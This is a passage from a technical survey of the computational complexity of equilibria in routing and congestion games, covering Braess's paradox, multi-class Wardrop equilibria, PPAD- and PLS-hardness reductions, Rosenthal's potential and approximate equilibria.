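| 1 to 2 | Λ − 1 | 2 − Λ | 2 |
| above 2 | Λ/2 | 0 | 1 + Λ/2 |

If the shortcut were closed, latency would be 1 + Λ/2. Closing it would therefore reduce everyone's latency whenever Λ is between 2/3 and 2, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

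Increasing the traffic Λ never reduces the equilibrium latency τ, even though it can reduce the load on a link. This is because the minimum of Φ is a convex function of Λ whose slope is τ.

Klimm and Warode compute the whole function when latencies are affine or consist of several linear pieces. Between breakpoints, every load changes at a constant rate. The algorithm finds these rates by solving the equations for an electrical network in which the slopes of the latencies are resistances and the travel times π_v are voltages. It then raises the traffic until a link comes into use, falls out of use or reaches a new piece of its latency function. At this breakpoint only one resistance changes, so the algorithm can update the previous solution instead of solving the equations again.

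With K breakpoints, this takes O(n^2.4 + n²K) steps if no two links reach a breakpoint at once. When several do, the algorithm can find the new rates by solving a convex quadratic programme. *Parametric Computation of Minimum-Cost Flows with Piecewise Quadratic Costs* states that the running time is polynomial in the length of the output in every case, including networks with several pairs of origins and destinations.

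The output itself may be exponentially long, even when all latencies are affine. Klimm and Warode show this by repeatedly replacing the shortcut in a Braess network with another Braess network. As traffic grows, the inner network passes through all its stages while the outer links v→t and s→w are still too slow for anyone to use. Then traffic shifts to the outer routes, and the inner network passes through the same stages in reverse as it empties. Each additional layer therefore doubles the number of sets of links in use. With j layers, a network of 2j + 2 nodes and 4j + 1 links has 2^(j+1) such sets, so 30 layers give 121 links and more than two billion sets.

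*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* gives a similar construction, in which a network with k paths has on the order of 2^(k/2) breakpoints. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini do not know whether a network with k paths can have more. In the five-path version, users abandon the innermost path when traffic reaches 2, return to it at 8 and abandon it for good at 14. The number of breakpoints is always finite with affine latencies, but can be infinite with other smooth latencies.

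An operator who accepts approximate answers can avoid the long list. *Approximate Parametric Computation of Minimum-Cost Flows with Convex Costs* (2022) describes two approaches for general convex costs. One replaces the marginal costs with piecewise linear functions and solves the resulting problem exactly. The other starts from solutions at a fixed number of traffic levels.

### The longest travel time

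A planner might want to minimise the longest latency of any user instead of the average. On parallel servers the equilibrium already does this, because if every server in use had latency below τ, their loads would add up to less than Λ. On a network the equilibrium can fail to do so, as the Braess example shows. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses proved in *Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks* (2007) that finding a routing that minimises the longest latency is NP-hard, even with one origin, one destination and affine latencies.

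A chain of Pigou's examples gives a short proof. Let g_1, …, g_k be whole numbers with sum G, and let one unit of traffic pass through k stages in a row. Stage i has two parallel links, one with constant latency 2g_i and the other with latency 2g_i x, where x is the traffic on that link. The routing with the lowest average latency sends half the traffic over each link, so the links have latencies 2g_i and g_i, and the average latency over the whole chain is 1.5G.

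Suppose some routing gets everyone through in at most 1.5G. No routing has an average below 1.5G, so this must be the optimal routing, and every user must take exactly 1.5G. A user's travel time is G plus the sum of the g_i at the stages where they use the slower link. That sum must be G/2, so the user's choices divide the numbers into two groups with equal sums. Conversely, if such a division exists, half the users can take the slower links in one group of stages and the other half can take them in the other group. With the numbers 3, 2 and 1, for example, half the users take the slower link only at the first stage and the rest take it at the other two, so everyone takes 9. An algorithm that minimised the longest travel time would therefore decide whether whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, an NP-complete problem.

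The difficulty is that the objective is not convex, because a path's latency counts only if someone uses the path. In the Braess network with Λ = 2/3, everyone's latency is 4/3 if all traffic uses the shortcut, and also if traffic splits evenly between the two paths that avoid it. If half the traffic follows each of these routings, the latency on the two paths that avoid the shortcut is 3/2.

The equilibrium is still a reasonable approximation. All users have the same latency at equilibrium, so the longest travel time equals the average. No routing can have a longest travel time below the lowest possible average, so the equilibrium's longest travel time is at most the price of anarchy times the smallest possible one. With affine latencies, this factor is 4/3. The chain of Pigou's examples reaches this ratio whenever the numbers can be split evenly, because the longest travel time is then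 2G at equilibrium and 3G/2 in the best routing.

Basu and colleagues found a similar difficulty when a planner wants low total delay but must treat users fairly. Their first fairness condition requires that no path assigned to users take more than θ times as long as any other path. Their second limits the comparison to other paths in use. For θ = 1, the first condition gives the ordinary equilibrium, which is easy to compute. For a range of larger θ, it is NP-hard to find the routing with the lowest total delay that satisfies either condition. It can be hard even to decide whether the socially optimal link loads can be divided into paths that satisfy the condition. A stricter rule applies the limit to every path whose links all carry traffic, whether or not anyone follows the whole path. Basu and colleagues can check this rule efficiently when the loads contain no cycles, but they leave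 open how hard it is to find the best routing that satisfies it.

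## Two kinds of traffic on the same servers

Suppose customers in Lisbon and Helsinki share two servers, one in each city. A queue delays everyone in it equally, but each group is close to one server and far from the other, so the two groups rank the empty servers by latency in opposite orders. The users are still tiny, but they now belong to two classes. In a multi-class Wardrop equilibrium, all users of a class have the same latency, and no server would be faster for that class, though latency may differ between classes. Such an equilibrium exists whenever latencies are continuous, but how hard it is to find depends on how the classes differ.

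### Different distances, shared queues

Let x_{c,i} be the load that class c puts on server i, and x_i the total load there. If d_{c,i} is the travel delay for class c and q_i(x_i) is the time that everyone spends at the server, class c has latency d_{c,i} + q_i(x_i). The Beckmann programme then gains one term:

Φ(x) = Σ_i ∫_0^{x_i} q_i(s) ds + Σ_c Σ_i d_{c,i} x_{c,i}.

The derivative of Φ with respect to x_{c,i} is the latency of class c on server i. The new term is linear, so Φ is still convex. The minima of Φ are therefore exactly the equilibria, and standard methods find an equilibrium in polynomial time. Total delay gains the same linear term, so the social optimum is no harder to compute than before.

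One can also treat the distances as roads, which gives an ordinary network with two origins. Each class starts at its own node, a link of constant latency d_{c,i} leads from there to server i, and both classes share the link that represents that server's queue. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (Griesbach, Harks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property for a carbon price, which adds a different constant to the cost of a road for each type of vehicle.

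In the example, let each server be a simple queue with a capacity of 10 jobs per second.

| Class | Traffic (jobs per second) | Travel delay to server 1 (ms) | Travel delay to server 2 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 8 | 10 | 60 |
| Helsinki | 3 | 60 | 10 |

At equilibrium, Lisbon sends 6 jobs per second to server 1 and 2 to server 2, and Helsinki sends all 3 of its jobs per second to server 2. Jobs spend 1/(10 − 6) seconds, or 250 ms, at server 1 and 200 ms at server 2. Lisbon's users have a latency of 260 ms on either server. Helsinki's users have a latency of 210 ms on server 2 and would have 310 ms on server 1.

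Several other differences between classes reduce to this case. If one class minds queueing twice as much as travelling, we can halve all its costs without changing which server it prefers, and its cost is again a constant plus the shared q_i. *Providing slowdown information to improve selfish routing* (Brown, 2022) applies this kind of rescaling to drivers with different degrees of altruism. If a truck slows everyone down as much as two cars do, we can count it as two cars. Traffic engineers call these conversion factors passenger car units, which the Indian Institute of Science lecture *Multi-Class User Equilibrium* covers.

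Equilibria on parallel links are also easy to compute when latencies have the form k_{c,i} x_i, with a different slope for every class and server but no constant term. Gairing, Monien and Tiemann (2006), in *Routing (Un-) Splittable Flow in Games with Player-Specific Linear Latency Functions*, prove that these games have a convex potential. The potential exists because users make the same choices whether they compare latencies or their logarithms, and ln k_{c,i} + ln x_i is again a class-specific constant plus a shared term. This argument doesn't extend to general networks, because the logarithm of a path's latency is not the sum of the logarithms of its links' latencies.

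### When the classes slow each other differently

In an example from the IISc lecture, 16 cars and 4 two-wheelers choose between two identical roads. With c cars and m two-wheelers on a road, the travel time is 30 + 1.5c + 5m for cars and 28 + 1.3c + 2.6m for two-wheelers. There are three equilibria:

| Cars on roads 1 and 2 | Two-wheelers on roads 1 and 2 | Car times | Two-wheeler times |
|---|---|---|---|
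| 8 and 8 | 2 and 2 | 52 and 52 | 43.6 and 43.6 |
| 1.33 and 14.67 | 4 and 0 | 52 and 52 | 40.1 and 47.1 |
| 14.67 and 1.33 | 0 and 4 | 52 and 52 | 47.1 and 40.1 |

The even split is unstable. If one two-wheeler moves from road 2 to road 1, about 3.3 cars must leave road 1 before car times are equal again. Road 1 is then 1.3 × 3.33 − 2.6 ≈ 1.7 time units faster than road 2 for two-wheelers, so more of them follow. With a single class of users and strictly increasing latencies, parallel links have only one equilibrium, and adding users to a road can't attract more of them.

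### From a matrix game to a routing problem

Griesbach and colleagues prove that finding a Wardrop equilibrium is PPAD-hard for two classes of traffic on parallel links, even if all latencies are linear. They start from a two-player matrix game in which each player picks one of n strategies, possibly at random. When player A picks strategy i and player B picks strategy j, A's cost is M_ij and B's cost is N_ij. At a Nash equilibrium, each player uses only strategies with the lowest expected cost against the other's choice. Finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete.

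The translation into a routing problem takes three steps:

1. Create n parallel links. Link i stands for the i-th strategy of both players.
2. Create one unit of traffic for each player. Let a_i and b_i be the loads that classes A and B put on link i.
3. Let class A have latency Σ_j M_ij b_j on link i, and class B have latency Σ_i N_ij a_i on link j.

If player B picks strategy j with probability b_j, player A's expected cost for strategy i is Σ_j M_ij b_j. Wardrop's condition, that each class uses only links with the lowest latency, is therefore the condition for a Nash equilibrium. The routing problem has only 2n² coefficients, so a fast algorithm for it would solve every two-player game quickly.

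For example, let a smuggler (A) and a patrol (B) each choose one of two harbours. Each cell gives the smuggler's cost, then the patrol's:

| | Patrol at harbour 1 | Patrol at harbour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler at harbour 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Smuggler at harbour 2 | 0, 1/3 | 1/2, 0 |

In the routing problem, class A has latency b_1 on link 1 and b_2/2 on link 2, and class B has latency a_2/3 on link 1 and a_1 on link 2. Neither class can put all its traffic on one link at equilibrium, because B's traffic would move to the link A uses and A's would then leave it. Both links must therefore have equal latency for each class. The equation b_1 = b_2/2 gives class B loads of 1/3 and 2/3 on links 1 and 2, and a_2/3 = a_1 gives class A loads of 1/4 and 3/4. The smuggler therefore picks harbour 1 with probability 1/4, and the patrol picks it with probability 1/3.

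With two links, this takes two equations. With n links, one could try every set of links that each class might use and solve linear equations for each combination, but there are about 4^n combinations.

The social optimum of these routing problems is trivial to compute, however. Total delay is Σ_ij a_i b_j (M_ij + N_ij), a weighted average of the sums M_ij + N_ij, so it is lowest when all of class A uses link i and all of class B uses link j, where (i, j) is a pair that minimizes M_ij + N_ij. In the example, this puts A on link 2 and B on link 1, for a total delay of 1/3, compared with 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12 at equilibrium.

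The proof uses latencies that ordinary servers don't have. Users don't slow others of their own class, and a class's latency on one link may depend on the other class's load on every link. In the example, class B's latency on link 1 depends only on class A's load on link 2. Griesbach and colleagues allow this dependence so that they can model traffic jams that spill back from one road onto another, and servers that share hardware might also affect each other. The proof doesn't cover links where latency depends only on the two classes' loads on that link, like the roads with cars and two-wheelers.

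### Class-specific slopes on a network

Klimm and Warode (2018), in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, had already proved PPAD-hardness with more natural latencies, although their proof requires a network. Each link's latency is an affine function of the total load on that link alone, and all users add equally to the load. Only the slope and the constant differ between classes.

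The network is a grid with n rows and n columns. Class A crosses from left to right and chooses a row, while class B crosses from top to bottom and chooses a column. Each class faces such a high constant latency on links meant for the other that it never uses them. The classes meet where A's row crosses B's column, and B's traffic delays A's there if that pair of strategies is costly for A in the matrix game.

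Class A's own traffic also adds to the load, which has no counterpart in a matrix game. Klimm and Warode therefore give every crossing T alternative links for class A. A's traffic splits evenly among them, while B's has to pass through all T in turn, so each link carries all of B's load but only 1/T of A's. Another T links reverse the roles of the two classes. If T is large, each class's own load hardly matters, and the routing equilibrium gives an approximate equilibrium of the game. Finding such an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard when the tolerance shrinks as a power of 1/n.

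The same grid works for two splittable players, each with one unit of traffic and their own affine latencies. To show that computing an equilibrium for splittable players is also in PPAD, Klimm and Warode follow an equilibrium as everyone's traffic grows in proportion from zero. When all players have the same latencies, traffic never has to decrease along this path, but with player-specific latencies it may have to fall for a while before it can rise again. The path from zero ends at an equilibrium for the full traffic. Other paths join any remaining equilibria in pairs, so the total number is odd except in degenerate cases.

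Meunier and Pradeau (2014) showed in *Computing solutions of the multiclass network equilibrium problem with affine cost functions* that the problem with tiny users is in PPAD, so this version is also PPAD-complete. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) extends membership to piecewise linear latencies. The result does not extend to curved latencies, because their exact equilibria may be irrational, and for queues they usually are.

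Meunier and Pradeau also give a polynomial-time algorithm for parallel links with a fixed number of classes. With two classes, each pair of equilibrium levels (τ_A, τ_B) is a point in a plane. Each server contributes three lines: one where τ_A equals class A's latency on the empty server, one where τ_B equals class B's, and one where both classes would tolerate the same load on the server. On either side of the third line, only the class that tolerates more load can use the server. The lines cut the plane into pieces, and each piece determines which servers each class may use. The algorithm solves a system of linear equations and inequalities for one piece after another until it finds an equilibrium. Ten servers give 30 lines and at most 1,801 pieces, counting regions, segments and crossing points.

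The results differ in their assumptions as follows:

| | Griesbach and colleagues | Klimm and Warode | Meunier and Pradeau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Parallel | Grid network | Parallel |
| Latency of a class on a link depends on | The other class's loads on all links | The total load on that link | The total load on that link |
| Who routes | Two classes of tiny users | Two classes, or two splittable players | A fixed number of classes |
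| Finding an equilibrium | PPAD-hard | PPAD-complete | Polynomial time |

Packet halving finds the equilibrium for any number of splittable players on parallel links in polynomial time, which means that hardness result also requires a network more general than parallel links.

### Without a convex potential

As with splittable players, the latencies can be the derivatives of a single function only if the two classes' loads affect each other's latency equally. This holds when the classes share a queue, because both effects equal q_i'. With class-specific slopes, the effects equal the two slopes, which differ (5 and 1.3 for the cars and two-wheelers), so no such function exists.

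Multiplying all two-wheeler times by 5/1.3 would make both effects 5 without changing anyone's choice of road. The latencies would then have a potential, but not a convex one. Its minima are the two lopsided equilibria, and the even split is a saddle point, where the potential falls in some directions and rises in others. In general, problems of Klimm and Warode's kind probably don't all have even a non-convex potential that a computer can evaluate quickly. If they did, finding an equilibrium would be in CLS, and PPAD would be contained in PLS.

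Monotonicity is a weaker condition that still allows fast computation. Take any two routings x and y, multiply the change in each load by the change in the corresponding latency, and add up the products. Latencies are monotone if this sum is never negative:

Σ_{c,i} (ℓ_{c,i}(x) − ℓ_{c,i}(y)) (x_{c,i} − y_{c,i}) ≥ 0.

Latencies are monotone if, roughly, when two classes share a link, each class's effect on its own latency is at least as strong as the average of their effects on each other. To compare two routings, multiply each class's change in flow on each link by its change in latency there, then add the products. If this sum is positive for every pair of different routings, the equilibrium is unique. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for monotone latencies, according to *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues,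 2025).

In the routing problems built from matrix games, the sum is Σ_ij (M_ij + N_ij) Δa_i Δb_j, where Δ denotes the change in load. Reversing the changes in A's loads reverses the sum's sign, so the latencies are monotone only if the sum is always zero. The game is then equivalent to a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain, and linear programming solves it quickly. But monotonicity isn't necessary for fast computation, since Meunier and Pradeau's algorithm also works for class-specific slopes that violate it. With three or more servers, such slopes violate monotonicity, even after rescaling, unless the ratio of the two classes' slopes is the same on every server.

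A common practical method fixes the loads of all classes but one, solves the convex problem for that class, and moves on to the next. In the smuggler example, the two classes would keep switching links in response to each other forever. With cars and two-wheelers, any small deviation from the even split grows by a factor of 5/3 per round until all the two-wheelers are on one road. Meunier and Pradeau quote a condition for convergence, which is that the effects between classes must be weak compared with those within each class.

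According to the IISc lecture, a related method, which fixes the loads on all other links, converges if the matrix of the latencies' derivatives is positive definite, a condition that implies strict monotonicity. Strict monotonicity alone is not enough if the method solves each subproblem completely. In one example with two links, class A's latency on link i is b_i + a_i/2, and class B's is b_i/2 plus A's load on the other link. Since each class's total traffic is fixed, the effects between the classes cancel out of the monotonicity sum. The sum is therefore positive for any two different routings, and the only equilibrium splits both classes evenly. Yet if the classes take turns rerouting, each response doubles the imbalance until both classes again switch back and forth between the links.

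Taking turns does work if only one kind of traffic affects the other. If trucks slow cars but not the reverse, one can compute the trucks' equilibrium first, then the cars' with the trucks' loads fixed. *A New Look at the Multiclass Network Equilibrium Problem* (Marcotte and Wynter, 2004) gives an algorithm that uses a weaker hierarchy of this kind and provably converges even when latencies are not monotone.

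The main result of Anagnostides and colleagues relaxes monotonicity further, to the Minty condition. This condition holds if there is a routing z that, compared with every other routing y, has no more total delay when both totals use the latencies at y. If latencies are monotone, every equilibrium has this property. The paper's algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of loads and the number of digits if latencies and their slopes are bounded.

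The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains every possible z and tests the routing at its centre. If that routing is not close enough to equilibrium, the algorithm takes a small step towards faster servers and evaluates the latencies there. These latencies rule out slightly more than half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm encloses the rest in a smaller one. Without the small step, the cut would pass through the centre, and the method can fail when the possible z form a very thin set. With the step, every possible z stays at least a fixed distance inside the ellipsoid, so the ellipsoid can't shrink forever and the search must reach an approximate equilibrium.

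Deciding whether the Minty condition holds is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. An operator doesn't have to check the condition first, because an extended version of the algorithm returns either an approximate equilibrium or a short proof that the condition fails.

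## Individual players choosing paths through a network

Suppose each of n players sends one vehicle from an origin to a destination along a single path. The vehicles are the same size, and each noticeably slows the others on its path. In 1973, the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the congestion game, a general model of this situation. Each player chooses one of several permitted sets of resources. On a network, the resources are links and the permitted sets are paths. If k players use resource e, each has latency ℓ_e(k) on it, which never falls as k grows. A player's total latency is the sum over the resources they use, and at a pure equilibrium no player can lower their own total by switching.

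If the vehicles differ in size, a pure equilibrium may not exist on a network, although one always exists in the earlier model of parallel servers. *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* proves that deciding whether one exists on a network is NP-hard.

### Rosenthal's potential

Rosenthal proved that equal-sized players always have a pure equilibrium. If k_e players use resource e, his potential is

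Φ = Σ_e [ℓ_e(1) + ℓ_e(2) + … + ℓ_e(k_e)].

This is the Beckmann potential with a sum in place of the integral. When a player leaves a path, the sum for each link on it loses its last term, ℓ_e(k_e), which is the latency the player had there, so Φ falls by the player's cost. When the player joins another path, the sum for each link on that path gains a term equal to the player's new latency there. The net change in Φ is therefore exactly the change in the player's cost.

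Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, give an example in which players A, B and C all travel from S to T, through X, Y or both. The latencies are:

| Link | One user | Two users | Three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X→T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| S→Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Y→T | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| X→Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |

At first, A takes S→X→Y→T, B takes S→X→T and C takes S→Y→T. Two selfish switches then lead to an equilibrium:

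| | Cost to A | Cost to B | Cost to C | Total cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 5 | 9 | 23 | 18 |
| C switches to S→X→T | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 | 17 |
| A switches to S→Y→T | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 15 |

When C switches, its cost and Φ both fall by 1. When A then switches, its cost and Φ both fall by 2. C's switch leaves the total cost unchanged, because B loses as much as A and C together gain, so Φ doesn't measure the players' total cost.

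Every improving switch lowers Φ, so a series of them must end at an equilibrium. If latencies are whole numbers, each switch lowers Φ by at least 1, so the number of switches is at most the initial value of Φ. This bound can be exponential in the length of the input, because a latency of a billion takes only 30 bits to write down.

### A common origin and destination

When all players have the same origin and destination, Fabrikant and colleagues find an equilibrium in polynomial time by minimising Φ over all routings. No player can gain by switching at the minimum, because the switch would lower Φ further. The algorithm has three steps:

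1. Replace each link with n parallel copies that can carry one unit each, at costs ℓ_e(1), ℓ_e(2), …, ℓ_e(n).
2. Find the cheapest way to send n whole units from the origin to the destination.
3. Divide this flow into n paths and give one to each player.

Latencies never fall as load increases, so some minimum-cost flow uses the copies of each link in order. If this flow sends k units over a link, the link adds ℓ_e(1) + … + ℓ_e(k) to the flow's objective value, which equals the link's contribution to Φ. Step 2 is a minimum-cost flow problem, so it can be solved in polynomial time. When all capacities are whole numbers, some minimum-cost flow consists of whole units, so no player has to split their traffic between paths.

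In the example, S→X becomes three copies with costs 2, 3 and 5. One standard algorithm sends one unit at a time along the lowest-cost available route, and may cancel flow it sent earlier. It can send the first unit along S→X→Y→T at a cost of 4, and the second along S→X→T at a cost of 5. The lowest-cost route for the third unit takes S→Y at a cost of 4, cancels the unit on X→Y, which subtracts 1 from the cost, and then takes the second copy of X→T at a cost of 3. The total is 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, and the result is the same equilibrium as before, with two players on S→X→T and one on S→Y→T.

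This method doesn't extend to players with different origins and destinations. Each unit of flow must then belong to a particular player, and the minimum-cost flow may split a player between paths. For congestion games in general, *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) proves that minimising Φ is NP-hard even with linear latencies. But an equilibrium only has to be a local minimum, where no single player can lower Φ, and a local minimum could be easier to find.

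### Different origins and destinations

Fabrikant and colleagues prove that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete when players choose paths between different origins and destinations. This problem is therefore as hard as any problem of finding a local minimum by repeated improvement. They prove the same for players who choose arbitrary sets of resources.

A short proof that equilibria are hard to find when players choose among arbitrary sets of resources starts from local max-cut, a PLS-complete problem. Given a graph with weighted edges, the task is to split its nodes into two groups so that moving any one node would not increase the total weight of the edges between the groups. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) uses a textbook construction to turn this into a congestion game. Each node becomes a player who chooses a group. Each edge of weight w becomes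 two resources, one for each group, with delay 0 for one user and w for two. For every edge at their node, a player uses the resource for their chosen group, so their total delay is the weight of their edges to others in the same group. Switching groups lowers this delay exactly when it increases the total weight of the edges between the groups, so the equilibria are the solutions to local max-cut. Local max-cut is PLS-complete even when every node has at most five edges, so equilibria are hard to find even when each player has only two options with at most five resources each.

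Finding an equilibrium stays hard even when all players have the same options. Fabrikant and colleagues create a separate new resource for each player and add it to all of that player's options. The resource adds no delay for one user but a prohibitive delay for two. When everyone can then choose from all the options, exactly one player chooses from each original player's set at equilibrium. This construction would fail on a network, because a player could enter at one player's origin and leave at another's destination. The result is therefore consistent with the fast flow algorithm.

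The original proof for networks is long and intricate. *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) gives a much simpler one that uses a grid with n rows and n columns. Player i starts at the left end of row i and must reach the bottom of column i, and all links lead right or down. Moving down adds no delay, but moving right adds more delay in lower rows, so player i's best path follows row i to column i and then goes down. The paths of any two players cross at exactly one point, where they delay each other by the weight of the edge between their nodes.

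Each player can also avoid the grid by taking a private link at a fixed cost. Ackermann and colleagues set this cost so that a player prefers the grid when their edges to other players on the grid make up less than half the total weight of their edges. The players on the grid then form one group in the max-cut problem, and those on private links form the other.

These proofs also show that from some starting positions, every series of selfish switches to an equilibrium is exponentially long. Finding an equilibrium that the players can reach from a given start is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. When players share an origin and destination, a computer can find an equilibrium quickly. Ackermann and colleagues prove that even then, an exponentially long series can be unavoidable for players who always switch to their best path.

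### When selfish moves end quickly

Ackermann and colleagues also show that sequences of best responses, in which players switch to their best option, always end quickly if each player's options are the bases of a matroid. These bases are sets of resources that all have the same size, called the rank. For any two bases, one can replace any resource that is only in the first with some resource that is only in the second and get another base. For example, a player might have to choose any three of ten servers, or a set of links that connects all the nodes of a network without forming a loop (a spanning tree).

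In the simplest case, each player chooses a single server, so each option has one resource and any permitted server can replace any other. We can bound the number of moves by listing every latency ℓ_e(k) that can occur, from lowest to highest, and replacing each latency in Φ with its position in the list. With n players and m servers, the list has at most nm values. A player who moves to a server with lower latency also moves to a lower position, so this new potential falls by at least 1. It has n terms of at most nm each, so there can be at most n²m moves. For 100 players and 10 servers, this is at most 100,000 moves, however large the latencies are. Ackermann and colleagues credit this result to Ieong and colleagues.

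For a matroid of rank r, a best response can be broken into one-for-one replacements, none of which increases latency. The same argument then gives a bound of n²mr. This bound holds for any latency functions, even if latency falls with load, and players may have different options, but they must all be the same size. Feldmann and colleagues showed that when jobs have different sizes, selfish moves can take exponentially long even on identical servers.

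The argument fails for paths because players compare sums of latencies. Suppose a player switches from one link with latency 5 to two links with latency 2 each, which lowers the player's total latency by 1. If 2 and 5 are the only values in the list, their positions are 1 and 2. The positions of the latencies on the player's path add up to 2 before and after the switch, so the new potential doesn't fall.

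Ackermann and colleagues discard any option that contains another option, then show that if the remaining set of options isn't a matroid, it allows an exchange of one resource for two. If they can also choose which resources the players share, they can combine such exchanges into a binary counter, where groups of players represent the k digits and their best responses count from 0 to 2^k − 1. Therefore, no weaker condition on the players' individual options could guarantee that best responses end quickly.

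Even with matroids, finding the equilibrium with the lowest total cost can be NP-hard. Suppose n players each choose a spanning tree in a network of n nodes, and a link has zero cost if exactly n − 1 players use it and a positive cost otherwise. The total cost can be zero only if the links in use form a single loop through all the nodes and each player leaves out a different link. Finding the lowest-cost equilibrium would therefore show whether such a loop exists, and deciding that is NP-complete. In this example, a link's cost can fall as more players use it, as it does when players share a fixed cost.

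### Randomised choices

Finding an equilibrium is no harder when players can choose paths at random, because every pure equilibrium is still an equilibrium. This version of the problem is in CLS, the intersection of PPAD and PLS, but its exact complexity remained open for years.

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete for general congestion games. They start from the gradient-descent problem on the unit square and build a game in which two teams each choose a point. Players gain most from keeping the two points close together, and much less from moving in the direction that improves the function. If the points are not where gradient descent would stop, some player can gain by moving slightly.

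The coordinates need exponentially many possible values, so Babichenko and Rubinstein assign each binary digit to a separate player. Moving a coordinate from 0111 to 1000 would then require four players to switch at once, so the construction adds a player who can override the last few digits. Other players compute the function one logical operation at a time. The resulting game requires interactions among groups of five players, and its resources are not links in a network.

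Anagnostides and colleagues extended the result to networks in September 2026. It holds even if the network has no loops and each link's latency is proportional to its number of users.

### The two-way decoding argument

The proof by Anagnostides and colleagues begins with a quadratic function p of variables between 0 and 1. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani had proved in 2025 that it is CLS-complete to find a point where gradient descent on such a function stops. The aim is to construct a game in which every equilibrium yields such a point.

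The construction starts with a game in which each player has two actions, and certain pairs of players share a payoff that depends on both their actions. If players randomise independently, the expected total payoff contains products of different players' probabilities but never the square of one probability, so a term such as z² in p has no direct counterpart.

Replacing z² with xy, where x and y are two copies of z, can make gradient descent stop at a wrong answer. For example, gradient descent on z² − 2z/3 stops only at z = 1/3. The replacement turns this function into xy − (x + y)/3, which has a stopping point at x = y = 1/3 but also one at x = 0 and y = 1, where raising x or lowering y would increase the function. The copies disagree there, and their average is 1/2 instead of 1/3. This problem is unavoidable because a function without squares always has a minimum at which every variable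 is 0 or 1.

Anagnostides and colleagues therefore encode a solution in these extreme points too. They place a fine grid over the possible values of p's variables and consider a search that moves one variable by one grid step at a time. A local minimum of this search is close enough to a stopping point of p that an exact stopping point can be computed from it. A standard translation turns the search into local max-cut, whose solution is a bit string.

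The final game contains a separate pair of copies of p's variables for each bit, as well as a control variable that represents the bit. (Each control is really two variables, which are always equal at equilibrium.) A quantity R, defined for each bit, affects both the control and the copies. There are two ways to decode an equilibrium:

- If some control is strictly between 0 and 1, its players must be indifferent between their two actions, which requires R = 0. R is also the term that can push the two copies apart. When it is zero, the other terms force the copies to be equal, and their common value is a stopping point of p.
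- If every control is 0 or 1, the controls form a string of bits. The sign of R for each bit then guarantees that flipping this bit would not improve the cut. The string is therefore a solution to local max-cut, which yields a stopping point of p.

The copies shift R slightly in the second case, but the max-cut weights are whole numbers and the total shift is less than 1, so the shift cannot make an improving flip look like a worsening one.

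Anagnostides and colleagues turn this game into a network by adapting the grid of Ackermann and colleagues. Each player has two sensible paths, one for each action, because fixed delays make all other paths too slow. Pairs of players delay each other where their paths meet. Since every latency must be proportional to the number of users, they imitate a fixed delay by adding 16N³ players who have no other route, where N is the number of original players, so that one more user hardly changes the latency.

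The hardness result applies to exact equilibria, or approximations with many correct digits. Correlated equilibria, a weaker concept, are easier to compute. In this kind of equilibrium, a coordinator draws a routing at random and tells each player only their own path, and no player can gain by deviating from it. Standard bounds on the price of anarchy also apply to these equilibria. With linear latencies, the bound is 2.5, compared with 4/3 for tiny users.

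### Approximate equilibria

Another option is to accept a pure routing in which players could gain only a little by switching paths. In an α-approximate equilibrium, no player can reduce their travel time by more than a factor of α by switching. With α = 1.1, for example, a player whose trip takes 11 minutes has no alternative that takes less than 10.

A routing with nearly minimal Φ may not be an α-approximate equilibrium, because a player whose cost is a tiny part of Φ could still reduce that cost by a large factor by switching paths. Skopalik and Vöcking proved in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* that for general congestion games, finding an α-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for any polynomial-time computable α, so even α = 1,000 doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case.

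This hardness depends on latencies that can jump when one more player arrives. If players share an origin and destination and one more user multiplies a link's latency by at most β, selfish moves can reach a (1 + ε)-approximate equilibrium in O(nβ log(nD)/ε) steps, where D bounds the latency. In *Inapproximability of Congestion Games*, Skopalik and Vöcking attribute this result to Chien and Sinclair and prove that it doesn't extend to players with different options. From some starting positions, every sequence of sizeable improvements is exponentially long, even without large jumps in latency.

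A suitable starting position and order of moves can avoid such sequences. Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for latencies that are polynomials with non-negative coefficients. For linear latencies it finds a (2 + ε)-approximate equilibrium as follows:

1. Give each player the path that would be fastest if nobody else were travelling.
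2. Sort the players into blocks by the latency of that path, with the highest latencies in block 1. Within a block, these latencies differ by at most a polynomial factor.
3. In phase i, let players in block i switch if this reduces their cost by a factor slightly above 2, and players in block i + 1 if it reduces theirs by a factor slightly above 1. They always switch to their best path. When no such moves remain, fix the paths of block i and start the next phase.

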